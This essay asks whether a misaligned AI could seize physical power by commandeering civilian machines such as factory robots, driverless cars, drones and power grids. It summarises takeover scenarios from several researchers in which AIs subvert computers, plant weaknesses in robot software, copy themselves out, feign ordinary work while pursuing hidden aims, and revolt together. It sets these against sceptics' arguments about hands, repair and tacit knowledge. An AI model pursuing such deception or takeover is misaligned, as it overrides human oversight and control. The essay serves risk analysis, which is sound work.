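# Commandeering civilian automation as a route to AI takeover

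## What civilian automation is and what commandeering it would mean

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish this from misuse, in which a person directs an AI to do harm. Many researchers worry that a sufficiently capable misaligned AI could bring about a takeover, in which AI systems gain power over people that people cannot reverse. An AI might get part of the way there through software alone, but in most accounts of takeover it eventually acts on the physical world, which requires machines. What physical power could an AI get from existing machines that are not weapons?

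Civilian automation means computer-controlled machines that act on the physical world and were built for non-military work, from welding robots to the systems that switch power lines. Commandeering them means gaining working control of machines that others own and directing them against the owners' wishes. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, written for the American policy research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) call the world's robots the "arms and legs" of a body whose brain could one day be an AI. They warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from acting for an adversary. Their warning concerns future robots run by AI far more general than today's, and mostly human adversaries. They think existing security practice, properly applied, could reduce the risk in most settings. Their count of robots includes mobile robots, autonomous vehicles and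 drones, but leaves out welding arms and factories, which are the machines that make things.

### Three routes to physical power

An AI could seize existing military arsenals or build its own industry instead of commandeering civilian machines. The table compares the three routes by what each would let an AI produce and destroy, the defences it would face, and the time it would need.

| | Seize arsenals | Build new industry | Redirect civilian machines |
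|---|---|---|---|
| Production | None | Nothing at first, very large later | Large already, but set up for other goods |
| Destructive force | Greatest | Whatever the new factories make | Less per machine, spread over many places |
| Defences | Strongest | Few, if people approve of the building | Commercial security, of uneven quality |
| Time needed | Short, once the AI has access | Years | Short to disrupt, longer to change what the machines do |

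Weapons are of little use except to destroy things. Michael Vermeer of RAND and two co-workers studied whether an AI could use known threats to kill everyone. He reported in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that even the roughly 12,000 warheads in the world's nine nuclear arsenals would most likely leave survivors. An AI seeking extinction would also have to control the key physical systems, persuade people to help it, and keep operating once nobody was left to support it. Extinction is much harder to achieve than takeover, since an AI might rule by threat without firing anything, so the result does not rule out using the arsenals for takeover. But it does show that the arsenals provide no way to keep the AI's own computers running.

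New industry would supply that, but slowly. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* estimates how long a fully automated economy would need to double its stock of robots and other machines. In 2022 American manufacturers produced value equal to about half that of their physical capital, so the capital would double in roughly two years if it were used only to make more of itself. Forethought shortens this to about a year by allowing for factories that run day and night and for better management by AI, and gives "a few years" as its more cautious estimate. These estimates apply only once robots can do all the physical work that people do, which they cannot do yet.

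An AI on this route might meet hardly any resistance. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), the researcher Carl Shulman described to Dwarkesh Patel an AI that has secretly subverted people's computers and waits while they build the factories, the robots and the automated army. In this scenario, the takeover happens when the army disobeys an order.

Civilian machines would appeal to an AI attempting a takeover because they already exist. Shulman remarked that an AI with plenty of cognitive ability but little equipment would at first favour actions that require knowledge over those that require a large stock of physical things. Commandeering would partly get round that limit, because the AI could use its skill with computers to take control of equipment that somebody else had paid for. Much of the disagreement about this route is over whether that equipment would suit the AI's purposes.

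The routes also overlap. Shulman's patient AI ends up redirecting machines that people built and own. Forethought expects a robot boom to begin with existing factories switching to making robots, so redirecting civilian machines could be the first phase of building new industry.

### The classes of machine

Two things decide most of what an AI could do with a machine: whether it can move, and who or what gives it orders.

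An industrial robot arm is a jointed arm, bolted to the floor, that welds, paints, lifts or assembles. It repeats a programme that an engineer wrote or taught it. Many arms connect to a plant network, while others connect only to the machines around them.

An automated factory combines such arms with machine tools, conveyors and the small industrial computers that coordinate them. Planning software sets what the factory makes and when, and managers can overrule it. The factory cannot move, and its outside connections vary considerably by owner. It usually also needs people to do some of the manual work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), a debate between Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluator METR and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra mentions almost fully automated factories in which someone still picks things up and puts them down.

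Warehouse robots carry shelves or boxes between storage and the people or robotic arms that pack orders. Central software assigns each robot its trips over a wireless network. The robots can move only across the mapped floor of one building.

Driverless vehicles carry passengers or goods on public roads. Onboard computers control steering and braking, while the operating company assigns trips and communicates with the vehicles over the mobile phone network. Cotra ranks these vehicles as more general than the factory robots of the last century because they can handle a wide range of situations, but they can only drive.

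Delivery drones carry small loads along software-planned routes, and one human supervisor typically watches several at once. They are mobile and networked, and they have to return often to charge and reload.

A grid control system is the set of computers that operators use to monitor an electricity network, open and close its switches, and adjust its power stations. Some actions are automatic, and others need a person in a control room. The equipment is fixed in place across a whole region, and the system must be networked because its purpose is to control that equipment remotely.

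General-purpose robots, some of them humanoid, are meant to do many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each. Some run on a robot foundation model, a large AI model that is trained on many tasks and often many robot bodies, and that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Others are steered remotely by a person. They walk or roll, and most have a network connection. Manufacturers so far make thousands or tens of thousands of them, and Cotra grants that they are not very useful yet, but Vermeer and colleagues worry most about this class. A hijacker is limited by the robot's abilities, and a robot with mobility, deft hands and enough onboard computing to run a powerful model could do far more than a hijacked vacuum cleaner.

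### Stopping, steering and retasking

Reports that someone "took control" of a machine can mean that the person stopped it, steered it, or retasked it. Steering is a greater achievement than stopping, and means choosing what the machine does within its normal work. Retasking is the greatest of the three, and means making the machine do work other than what it was set up for.

The definition of control in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why these differ so much in difficulty. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, as well as "requisite variety", which is enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.

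A robot arm that welds car doors stands in a fenced cell with a welding gun on its wrist. Clamps hold two sheets of steel in exactly the right place, and a conveyor brings the next pair.

This arm is designed to stop at almost any interruption, such as a power failure, an open gate, an odd sensor reading or an empty conveyor. Someone who wants to stop it needs to break only one link in the loop and doesn't have to understand the others. But a stopped arm makes nothing for anyone. Chin and colleagues insist that people can lose control without an AI gaining any, and a stopped production line is a clear example.

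Steering the welding arm means giving it different weld points, a different sequence or a slower pace. Every link in the control loop has to keep working, and whoever gives the commands must know the work cell well enough not to drive the weld gun into a clamp. Even so, the gain is modest because the arm is still welding doors, however fast or well it does so.

Suppose instead that an AI wanted the arm to assemble gearboxes for robots. Most of the work would lie outside the software. Somebody would have to replace the welding gun with a gripper, make new clamps, bring different parts, add finer sensors, change the machines on either side of the arm, and test the new routine until it works reliably. Some arms can swap their own tools, but only for ones that somebody has already put in the rack. People do nearly all of this work today, so an AI with complete command of the arm's computer would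 still lack the gripper, the clamps and the parts. Much more capable AI might overcome this by using robots that could do a fitter's job. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines a conversion across a whole industry, in which car factories switch to making robots while superintelligent AI directs the robots' movements or, as a halfway stage, coaches unskilled workers by phone.

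The gap between the levels of control varies with the machine. Someone who can steer a driverless car can already use it for nearly everything it can do. Cutting a grid's supply does most of the possible damage, so the ability to stop a grid matters much more than the ability to stop a single robotic arm. General-purpose robots are meant to eliminate the gap between steering and retasking, since a new instruction would be enough to give them a new task. The gap is widest for robotic arms and factories. An AI that wanted to produce things would therefore need the hardest kind of control over the machines that are hardest to retask. The fact that someone has halted a plant is very weak evidence that anyone could make it produce something else.

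### Breaking in and being put in charge

An AI might reach these machines by breaking into systems it has no permission to use. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise on such a case, in which current and former officials and policy analysts played the US president's senior security advisers. The players first hear of a cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. A week later in game time they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out and have begun taking over factories.

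The designers wrote the intrusion into the script, so the exercise is no evidence that one would succeed. It is more informative about the response. In every run, players wanted to shut down the machines at risk but doubted that the United States could do so on a wide scale. Stopping machines is the easiest level of control, and defenders can use it too. It hinders an AI that needs working factories more than one that only wants disruption.

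The other possibility is delegated control, where the owners put the AI in charge. Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, thinks the most likely catastrophe happens in this setting. He describes a world where AI systems already design and run warehouses, factories and data centres before anything goes wrong, and other AI systems do most of the monitoring. Commandeering then begins when the AI departs from what the owners want, and it doesn't need to break into anything. Such an AI could also come much closer to retasking a plant than an intruder could, because a plant's manager can order new tooling and have the staff fit it. Christiano did not think the world had reached that point in early 2023. He told his audience that people would probably have been all right if every system trained with deep learning had turned on them at once.

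How far owners will go in this direction is uncertain. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) mentions competitive pressure and strong trust in AI decisions as reasons for handing over important decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes passive loss of control, in which over-reliance on AI erodes human control, from active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines the measures meant to restrain it. If owners put an AI in charge of their plants, passive loss of control could turn into active loss of control.

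Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, object that delegation alone is not disempowerment, since people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system and institutions able to revise the arrangement. That is correct, but these safeguards only help if people can use them when they need to. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how advanced AI affects the security of critical infrastructure, finds that opacity, speed and delegated autonomy all make intervening harder, so the people with formal authority may not have effective control during an incident.

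### Closure and self-sufficient AI

An AI's machines would wear out no matter how it acquired them. Closure is the share of an industrial system's parts, energy and upkeep that the system can produce itself. A car plant has very little closure because its steel, chips, electricity and spare parts come from elsewhere. The forum post *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* calls the entire economy the smallest technological system that can physically reproduce itself. Forethought also doubts that individual robots will copy themselves, and expects replication to come from sets of factories that make parts for one another's machines.

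In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems with enough physical industry to maintain and multiply themselves if all people were gone. Such systems would have to repair their power stations and buildings, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips. They must already have this industry, not just the ability to build it. If people were still building and maintaining the power stations when they vanished, even a very capable AI might fail to get robots into place before the electricity ran out.

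Cotra thinks an AI would need to be self-sufficient before it killed everyone, because otherwise it would not survive either. But she does not treat self-sufficiency as a requirement for takeover, and thinks it plausible that AI systems could firmly control the world while people still did key physical jobs. On that view, the machines an AI commandeered would not have to run the whole economy, as long as they gave it enough control over the people who ran the rest.

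## The case that civilian machines would give an AI enough physical power

Cotra thinks people might go on doing some of the physical work after a takeover. If they did, an AI would need only enough machinery to keep them from taking power back. Hardly anyone has argued separately that civilian machines would provide this. The case for it comes from three accounts of takeover, by Paul Christiano, Holden Karnofsky and Carl Shulman, who each discuss factories and robots as part of a larger story.

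### Christiano's world of wide deployment

In the scenario Christiano describes in a 2023 talk, AI systems run factories and warehouses, design and operate robots, write most code, and make most financial trades before anything goes wrong. They would also do the fighting in a war. People in all these fields rely on AI to tell them what is going on, so an AI would have little left to seize.

Christiano expects this to happen for ordinary commercial reasons. A firm that puts an AI in charge of something today has to understand both the AI and the job fairly well, but AI can take over that work too. The less people understand, the more they have to judge an AI by its results. Christiano doesn't think this loss of understanding is bad in itself. He remarked that he already has no idea how an Amazon warehouse works, and trusts that somebody does. But he claims that if all the AI systems in such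 a world wanted to disempower humanity, they would quite likely succeed. He thinks this would be true even in futures that go well, where the AIs could take over but don't want to.

A single misbehaving AI would fail because the others would oppose it or alert people, but Christiano worries that AIs trained in similar ways will share the same fault. Each would behave while it expected the others to, and join a revolt once it expected the revolt to succeed. He compares this to a human coup, and suggests that a war could trigger such a revolt by making it harder for people to notice problems and respond.

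A member of the audience objected that people already depend on machines to this extent, since losing the power grid would kill a large fraction of humanity. Christiano found that plausible, but his argument was about one class of AI systems, not every electronic device. He had also remarked that people would probably have survived a revolt by the AI systems of early 2023, but he added that this was not totally obvious and would depend on how cleverly the systems revolted.

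By November 2026 Paul Christiano was far more alarmed. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him telling an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems would "call the shots" as people do now, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the odds at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk for the next year alone nearer 10% than 1%, and gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, AI much better than people at almost everything, in the same period. Three years earlier, another piece by Patel, also titled *Paul Christiano*, had listed his forecasts for very powerful AI as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers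 reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) says he has long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz comments in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have outlined much the same world in 2016. That seems true of why AIs might revolt, but the account of how they would gain physical power has changed since 2023. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises the new scenario: a swarm of AI agents gains control of the company that made it, copies itself out, takes over infrastructure that runs on the internet, and then overthrows the US government. This scenario does not involve factories or robots, or the world first spending years putting AI in charge of them. The 2026 warning makes takeover seem more urgent, but it does not strengthen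 the case that an AI would use civilian machines to achieve it.

### Karnofsky's count of copies

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that an AI could defeat people without being cleverer than them, if it matched a person working remotely from a computer and existed in very large numbers.

Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky supposed that training the first such AI would take 10^30 operations and that one copy would need 10^14 operations per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running some 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population, and more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money and rent more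 computers until there were billions of them. The inputs are rough guesses, but the argument allows for large errors. If each copy needed ten times as much computation, there would still be 30 million of them.

The AIs are copies of a mind running on a server, so they cannot lift anything, and people could switch them off. Karnofsky replies that they could recruit human allies to rent property for them, or appear to do their jobs while working on something else, until they had a site that was safe from shutdown. From there they could buy more property and build factories.

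Karnofsky also expects that businesses will by then have put AIs in charge of many cars and robots, because doing so is profitable. These machines would help a large number of AIs gain physical force faster, but he does not think the danger depends on them. A world that had deployed very little AI might even be at greater risk, because an AI that copied itself would have few competitors for computers.

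### Shulman on robots and industry

Shulman says the most about the physical side. In the first of his two 2023 interviews with Patel, he supposed that AIs equivalent to hundreds of millions of researchers had used up the easy improvements in software. He said they would next turn to equipment that computers can already operate. They could quickly solve self-driving, run many cars and robots at once to collect data, and become good at operating anything wired for remote control.

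Patel suggested that existing robots might lack the dexterity for much physical labour. Shulman did not dispute this and added, "There's also not very many of them." Manufacturers were then making hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, and he thought hands would be the scarcest thing.

People could do the physical work at first. Shulman argued that even factory workers spend much of their time looking at things and deciding what to do. An AI could do that part and coach untrained workers by phone, as Kokotajlo also imagines. Office workers whose jobs AI had taken over could move into manual work, which would multiply the labour available for building robots.

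The robots would come from the car industry, which made over 60 million cars a year and took in more than two trillion dollars, compared with tens of billions for the industrial robot industry. Shulman estimated that if the car industry produced the same mass of robots instead, it could make a billion human-sized ones a year. The weights roughly match, since 60 million cars of 1.5 tonnes weigh as much as a billion robots of 90 kilograms. But a kilogram of robot is harder to make than a kilogram of car, and Shulman noted that it costs more. He cited as a precedent the conversion of American industry in the Second World War, which took several years without help from AI.

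He then estimated how fast such an industry could double. A $50,000 robot that replaced a very productive factory worker might do work worth a few hundred thousand dollars a year, and so pay for itself within months. Doubling the whole industry takes longer because the factories have to double too. A company normally spreads the cost of a factory over about ten years of output, but an industry that doubles in a year has to recover most of the cost in that year, which makes capital roughly ten times as expensive. Shulman expected costs to fall by about the same factor through mass production, better designs and no longer having to pay for human skill. He concluded that the stock of robots would double in less than a year, and later in a matter of months. The estimate depends heavily on that tenfold saving, which he based on how costs have generally fallen as industries grew.

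In the second interview, Shulman applied this to takeover. Even if people never built a robot army, he said, an AI could control the industrial capacity, because "it's all AI operated anyway". Patel objected that nobody would be naive enough to give one AI command of all the robots. Shulman answered that in this scenario people had already lost control of their computers, and that AIs had designed the robots' software to be vulnerable. This is the closest any of the three comes to saying that civilian machines would be enough without weapons.

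He was less sure about an AI that revealed its intentions early. It would still need the world's supply chains, and it would be running in large data centres that people could identify and attack. He put the chance of a forcible takeover at one in four or one in five.

### The argument in six premises

Together the three accounts suggest the following argument:

1. The stock of civilian machines is large and growing.
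2. Software can reach the machines and operate them.
3. Their owners guard them less well than armed forces guard weapons.
4. An AI could turn them to new work.
5. They would last long enough for the AI to use them.
6. They could make more machines like themselves.
7. Therefore, an AI that controlled them would have enough physical power for a takeover.

Some takeover plans would need less than this. For instance, an AI holding a country to ransom by disrupting its transport and electricity would not have to give any machines new tasks. The table shows what each of the three men contributes.

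| Premise | Christiano (2023) | Karnofsky | Shulman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and growing stock | Assumes it | Expects it, because automation pays | Grants that robots are few, argues that they will multiply |
| Within reach of software | Assumes AI already runs the machines | Expects AI to run many of them | Asserts it for anything wired for remote control |
| Weaker guard than weapons | No mention | Calls computer security poor in general | Calls computer security much worse than physical security |
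| New work | No mention | Asserts it in passing | Argues it from the car industry |
| Long enough life | No mention | No mention | Relies on people for upkeep |
| Self-extension | No mention | Asserts it in passing | Argues it, with doubling times |

Christiano doesn't need to address most of the list because his scenario begins after the owners have put AI in charge of the machines, when it hardly matters how well they guard them against intruders. But the AIs in his scenario also handle law enforcement and would fight wars, so they control weapons as well as warehouses. His conclusion may well be right for that scenario, but it doesn't show that warehouses and factories alone would have given the AIs enough power.

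None of the sources cited here directly argues that civilian machines are easier to capture than weapons. Shulman's remark comes closest, but he was comparing computer security with physical security, and modern weapons also run on computers.

In his account of retasking, the car industry switches to making robots under AI management, with people doing the manual work. Humanoid robots might eventually replace those people. In the forum discussion *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, one contributor expects an AI to want humanoids "not as weapons but as operators of human machinery". The contributor also thinks an AI would be most exposed to attack while building this robotic infrastructure.

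The three men say least about upkeep. In Shulman's main scenario, people don't know anything is wrong, so they keep servicing the machines. He discusses wear only when he imagines far more advanced technology, in which a compact set of equipment makes parts faster than they wear out. He said that with current technology, an industrial base would have to be very large to rebuild itself. Fast growth would make durability less important, since a stock of machines that doubles every year can lose a fifth of them to breakdowns and still expand. Without growth, the AI would have only the machines it took, and their number would fall each year as they broke down.

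Even if all six premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. They establish that an AI could have many useful machines, but whether those are enough depends on what people still have to fight back with. Shulman's answer is that the new industry would outgrow everything else. More recent accounts give a different answer. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) quotes Cotra as an example of the common view, in which rogue AIs come to control an AI company when governments and militaries may already depend completely on its systems. Steckler doubts that an AI could seize military power this way. If it could, its power would come mainly from the military's dependence on AI, and civilian machines would be secondary.

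### Machines that do not exist yet

All three accounts are mainly about machines that have yet to be built. In 2023 Christiano pictured the economic impact of AI doubling every year from billions of dollars to trillions, a thousandfold increase that would take about ten years. Karnofsky's figures assume that human-level AI arrives around 2036. Shulman's billion robots a year come only after AI has surpassed human researchers.

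Forecasters disagree widely about when AI will be able to do physical work. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil predicts that in 2027 AIs will be able to control robots well enough to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who debates him, expects superintelligence in 2027.

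The argument from civilian machines is weaker if superintelligence arrives early. An AI that made its attempt in 2027 would find roughly the machines that exist now, however intelligent it was, because building factories takes much longer than copying software. Anyone who accepts Christiano's new timetable and still thinks civilian machines would be decisive must believe that a superintelligence could manage with far fewer of them than Shulman describes. The alternative is that the AI would first gain power by some other means and have people build the machines afterwards.

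## The case that the machines would fail without people

Sceptics argue that civilian machines could not support an AI that had turned against people, because the machines need those people for repairs, supplies and odd jobs.

The fullest exchange on this is the 2026 debate between Cotra and Lee in the magazine Asterisk, with Clara Collier asking the questions. They disagreed about when AI will be self-sufficient, with no need for people. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance of it happening within twenty years below 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

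Cotra proposed this milestone in Planned Obsolescence because people were arguing over whether existing models already counted as artificial general intelligence, a term she finds too vague to be useful. Self-sufficiency is easier to picture, and it bears directly on the risk of extinction. Reaching it takes deployment as well as ability, but she doesn't expect deployment to lag far behind ability. Once AI can handle every step of its own production, she thinks AI companies and chipmakers will race to automate, and she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

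Cotra and Lee agree that machines currently depend on people. In a later issue of Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that removing people from any major sector of the economy would reduce its output to zero, as it always would have. Combine harvesters greatly increase what farmers can produce, but without farmers they would sit idle. She calls the point at which machines could produce anything by themselves "adequacy". AI research may be close to it, and she expects AI to outdo people at research a few years later. The resulting systems would learn to run robots and chip plants from far less data than current ones need. Her forecast about robots therefore rests largely on a forecast about software, while Lee's is based on years of reporting on robots.

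### Hands

Lee grants that humanoid robots can walk and pick things up, but he thinks their hands are far worse than human ones. Lifting something without crushing it takes exactly the right force, which people judge using a great many touch sensors.

He was partly recalling *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, an essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose companies' products include the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Brooks reports that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. The most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s. Nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry.

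Brooks doubts that more training will solve the problem. Computers learned to recognise speech and images using techniques that engineers had developed to record sound and pictures and transmit them to people. Nobody has comparable techniques for touch, so a robot that learns from videos of people's hands learns nothing about what the hands feel. Brooks sells wheeled warehouse robots, which gives him a commercial reason to doubt humanoids, but his point about the missing touch data doesn't depend on that.

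Cotra replies that poor software probably holds robots back more than poor hardware does, as she thinks it did with self-driving cars. If so, an AI clever enough to use existing hardware would have a growing supply of it. She admits that she would like to know more about the physical limits, such as whether anyone could build a great robotic hand for $100 million.

An experiment that Brooks describes gives her some support. In Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long, but she did light it. This is weak evidence about robots because she could still feel the rest of her hand, but it suggests that a good brain can make up for a lot of missing touch if it has time. Lee himself thinks that cheap, reliable robots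 with bad hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people had redesigned other machines to have bigger knobs.

### Durability and repair

Lee also doubts that robots will last. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals. He imagines a prototype robot that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repairs after a few days. Even after someone builds a prototype that can do everything a person can, he expects that producing 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots will take ten to twenty years.

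Cotra asked whether forecasters should extend the trend, as they do for solar panels and batteries, if everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee accepted this for manufacturing costs, which fall fairly predictably as output grows, but not for reliability. He said Waymo's driving software could handle 99% of cases ten years ago, and it was very hard to predict how long the company would need to reach 99.99%.

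Her other reply was that AI might skip conventional robots. Superintelligent systems in a data centre could direct people and robots in laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee did not rule this out, but thought it might take decades. The reply also does little to support the claim that commandeering matters, since an AI that needed an entirely new kind of machine would have limited use for existing welding arms and delivery vans.

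### The slow spread of working products

Lee's favourite example is a very simple robot, a box on wheels made by a company called Starship that delivers lunch along sidewalks at four miles an hour. Six years before the debate, he went to see the robots at George Mason University in Virginia. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects the reasons include the engineering needed to make them reliable, the labour needed to maintain them, and low profit margins.

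Later events support him on the profits. In 2026 Starship announced it would leave American campuses to concentrate on groceries. According to Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026), the robots had only about seven months of work a year on campus. A Starship executive compared 12 or 13 deliveries a day for six or seven months with 15 a day all year, which is roughly twice as many per robot. Food On Demand puts the company's fleet at just over 3,000 robots, about 1,200 of which served American campuses.

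In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks sees the same slowness across hardware in general. He recalls a 1987 talk about a self-driving car on a motorway near Munich. Almost forty years later, Waymo leads the American market with a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. Brooks thinks a technology needs more than fifty years of use at scale to reshape the world economy.

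Cotra answers that the incentives to make AI will be much stronger than the incentives to deliver lunch. AI companies already strain the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures most advanced chips, and she expects heavy pressure to expand production within a few years. She also questioned the historical comparison in an interview with Rob Wiblin. People who expect slow change, she said, look at the last 150 years, when electricity and computers arrived but growth in leading economies stayed around 2% a year. People who expect fast change look back 10,000 years and see growth rising from perhaps 0.1%. They expect it to rise again once AIs and robots can do everything needed to make more AIs and robots. But Lee argues that this condition is a long way off, and the longer history doesn't refute that.

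Cotra's recent record suggests that she is, if anything, too cautious about software. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026), she wrote in March that she had underestimated AI again, because her January predictions were already starting to come true. Her record on software has less bearing on how quickly anyone can build and maintain robots.

The slow spread of products matters even if an AI wouldn't care about profit, because before a takeover it could commandeer only civilian machines that people had found worth buying.

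### Tacit knowledge

Lee asked his listeners to imagine that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan have tacit knowledge, learned on the job and never written down, such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. The essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes, makes the same point about organisations in general, and adds that much of this knowledge cannot be learned passively.

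Cotra replied that companies will train AI on these jobs because automating them is profitable, so the AI will have the knowledge before it needs it. Cotra also argued that AI may become so good at learning that it can read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee wasn't sure automation would be so profitable. He said chip plants have probably automated most of their routine work already, and still need people for when a machine breaks. Replacing those people would save their wages, but it might not make the plant run much faster. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more plants, since a shortage of trained staff limits how many a company can open. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, but thought the difficulty of passing on tacit knowledge might be what prevents companies from building them.

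Cotra's first reply works only for an AI that the owners have put in charge, or at least trained on the job. An AI that broke into a chip plant's computers would not have the experience of the plant's engineers. It would have to learn by trial and error, using up materials and wearing out equipment it might not be able to replace.

### The last 1%

Lee thinks a simple robot that does 90% of the work is a better buy than a humanoid for most jobs, as long as a person can set a box of parts beside it. He expects automation to reach 95% or 99% of a job, and firms to hire people for the rest and expand the whole system. The remaining tasks would be scattered around the world. If a factory needs a material from a mine in Chile, someone has to be there when the mine's robot gets stuck. Other people have to climb telephone poles and crawl under buildings to connect cables.

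Driverless taxis already depend on people. Brooks counts three groups who help Waymo's cars: customer agents, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers who shut doors that passengers leave open. Fortune (2026) reports that drivers have earned up to $24 for closing a door and up to $80 for towing a car, and that many Waymo cars needed towing when a power cut in San Francisco immobilised them.

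Delivery robots also need more human help than their makers' figures suggest. Avride, which replaced Starship at George Mason, says its robots complete 99% of deliveries without human assistance, according to FFXnow's *New brand of delivery robots takes over George Mason University’s Fairfax campus*. Brooks counts at least three people for every food delivery, because somebody loads the robot, the customer unloads it, and a remote operator can take over if something goes wrong. The two claims are compatible if Avride's figure covers only the robot's journey.

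Some of these gaps would be easy to close. Waymo could presumably fit motors to its doors, but it can also pay someone a few dollars to shut them. The need for people therefore partly reflects cost, and it understates what machines could do if engineers had to manage without help. But an AI that commandeered the existing cars would get cars with ordinary doors. Companies design machines assuming people will be nearby, and they have had little reason to automate the last few jobs.

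Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the physical tasks. She thinks the automation of physical work will follow a similar course to that of intellectual work. Programmers first automated narrow intellectual tasks, such as arithmetic and chess, one at a time. Later, training on a very broad range of material produced systems that could code, converse and write essays at around the same time.

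Lee and Cotra would also interpret the same evidence differently. If specialised robots improved quickly but manufacturers made few humanoids, Lee would conclude that people were still essential, while Cotra would count any automation of chip plants and power stations as progress towards self-sufficiency. They agree that a rapid rise in the number of cheap, reliable humanoids would support Cotra's view, and she said that stagnation in general-purpose robotics would move her forecast to a later date.

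### Why killing everyone first would be self-defeating

If the sceptics are right about the present, an AI that killed everyone now would soon stop running. AI Impacts makes this argument in reply to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that losing to a powerful AI would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. AI Impacts points out that both sides can lose a conflict. People run the power stations and make the chips and replacement parts, so an AI that killed them would destroy what it needs to keep running.

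An AI might work out how to do all this itself, but it could be confident of success only after testing its skills. AI Impacts argues that such tests would be much easier to notice than an AI lying about its goals, since running a chip plant is hard to hide. The AI could instead force or persuade the necessary workers to help until it no longer needed them. But these workers live in many countries, and winning over all of them would be much harder than winning over a small, chosen group.

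The argument applies only to an AI that wants to survive. AI Impacts thinks most AIs that would want to kill everyone would also want to survive, because an AI usually has reason to seize the world's resources only if it has long-term goals, which also give it a reason to stay running. It accepts that an AI might still destroy both itself and humanity, just as some murderers kill themselves as well as their victims.

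One reader objected that the post overstates the AI's difficulties because it includes no serious attempt to solve them from the AI's point of view. The claim about detection also looks weaker if Cotra is right about incentives. If companies were competing to build chip plants that ran themselves, the tests would look like ordinary business and the owners would pay for them.

Vermeer argues in Scientific American that even a suicidal AI would need to carry on without human support to cause extinction, because the killing would take a long time. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The AI would have to keep hunting for isolated survivors after the society that supplied its electricity had collapsed. Vermeer nevertheless thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI that met this and his team's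 other requirements for extinction, perhaps without intending to.

### Needing people and ruling them

These arguments make a strong case that AI cannot yet survive without people. Cotra accepts this but rejects the separate claim that AI cannot hold power while people still work for it.

Lee comes close to agreeing with Cotra. She asked him about an AI that directs people through cameras and earpieces, so that they need no expertise. He said that with willing workers, an AI could run an entire society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything people do. He thought it would take tens of millions of people rather than the thousand she had suggested, and he didn't think they would put up with it. That last doubt is political, and his arguments about hands, repairs and chip plants don't support it.

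Rulers have always depended on the people they rule, but workers can use this dependence against a ruler only if they know who is in charge, can act together and are prepared to accept the hardship. In Christiano's scenario, where AI is widely deployed, many workers might not know that anything had changed, since they would be doing the same jobs for the same employers. Those who did know would find it hard to organise a strike that harmed only the AI, because the power stations that supply its data centres also supply their homes and hospitals.

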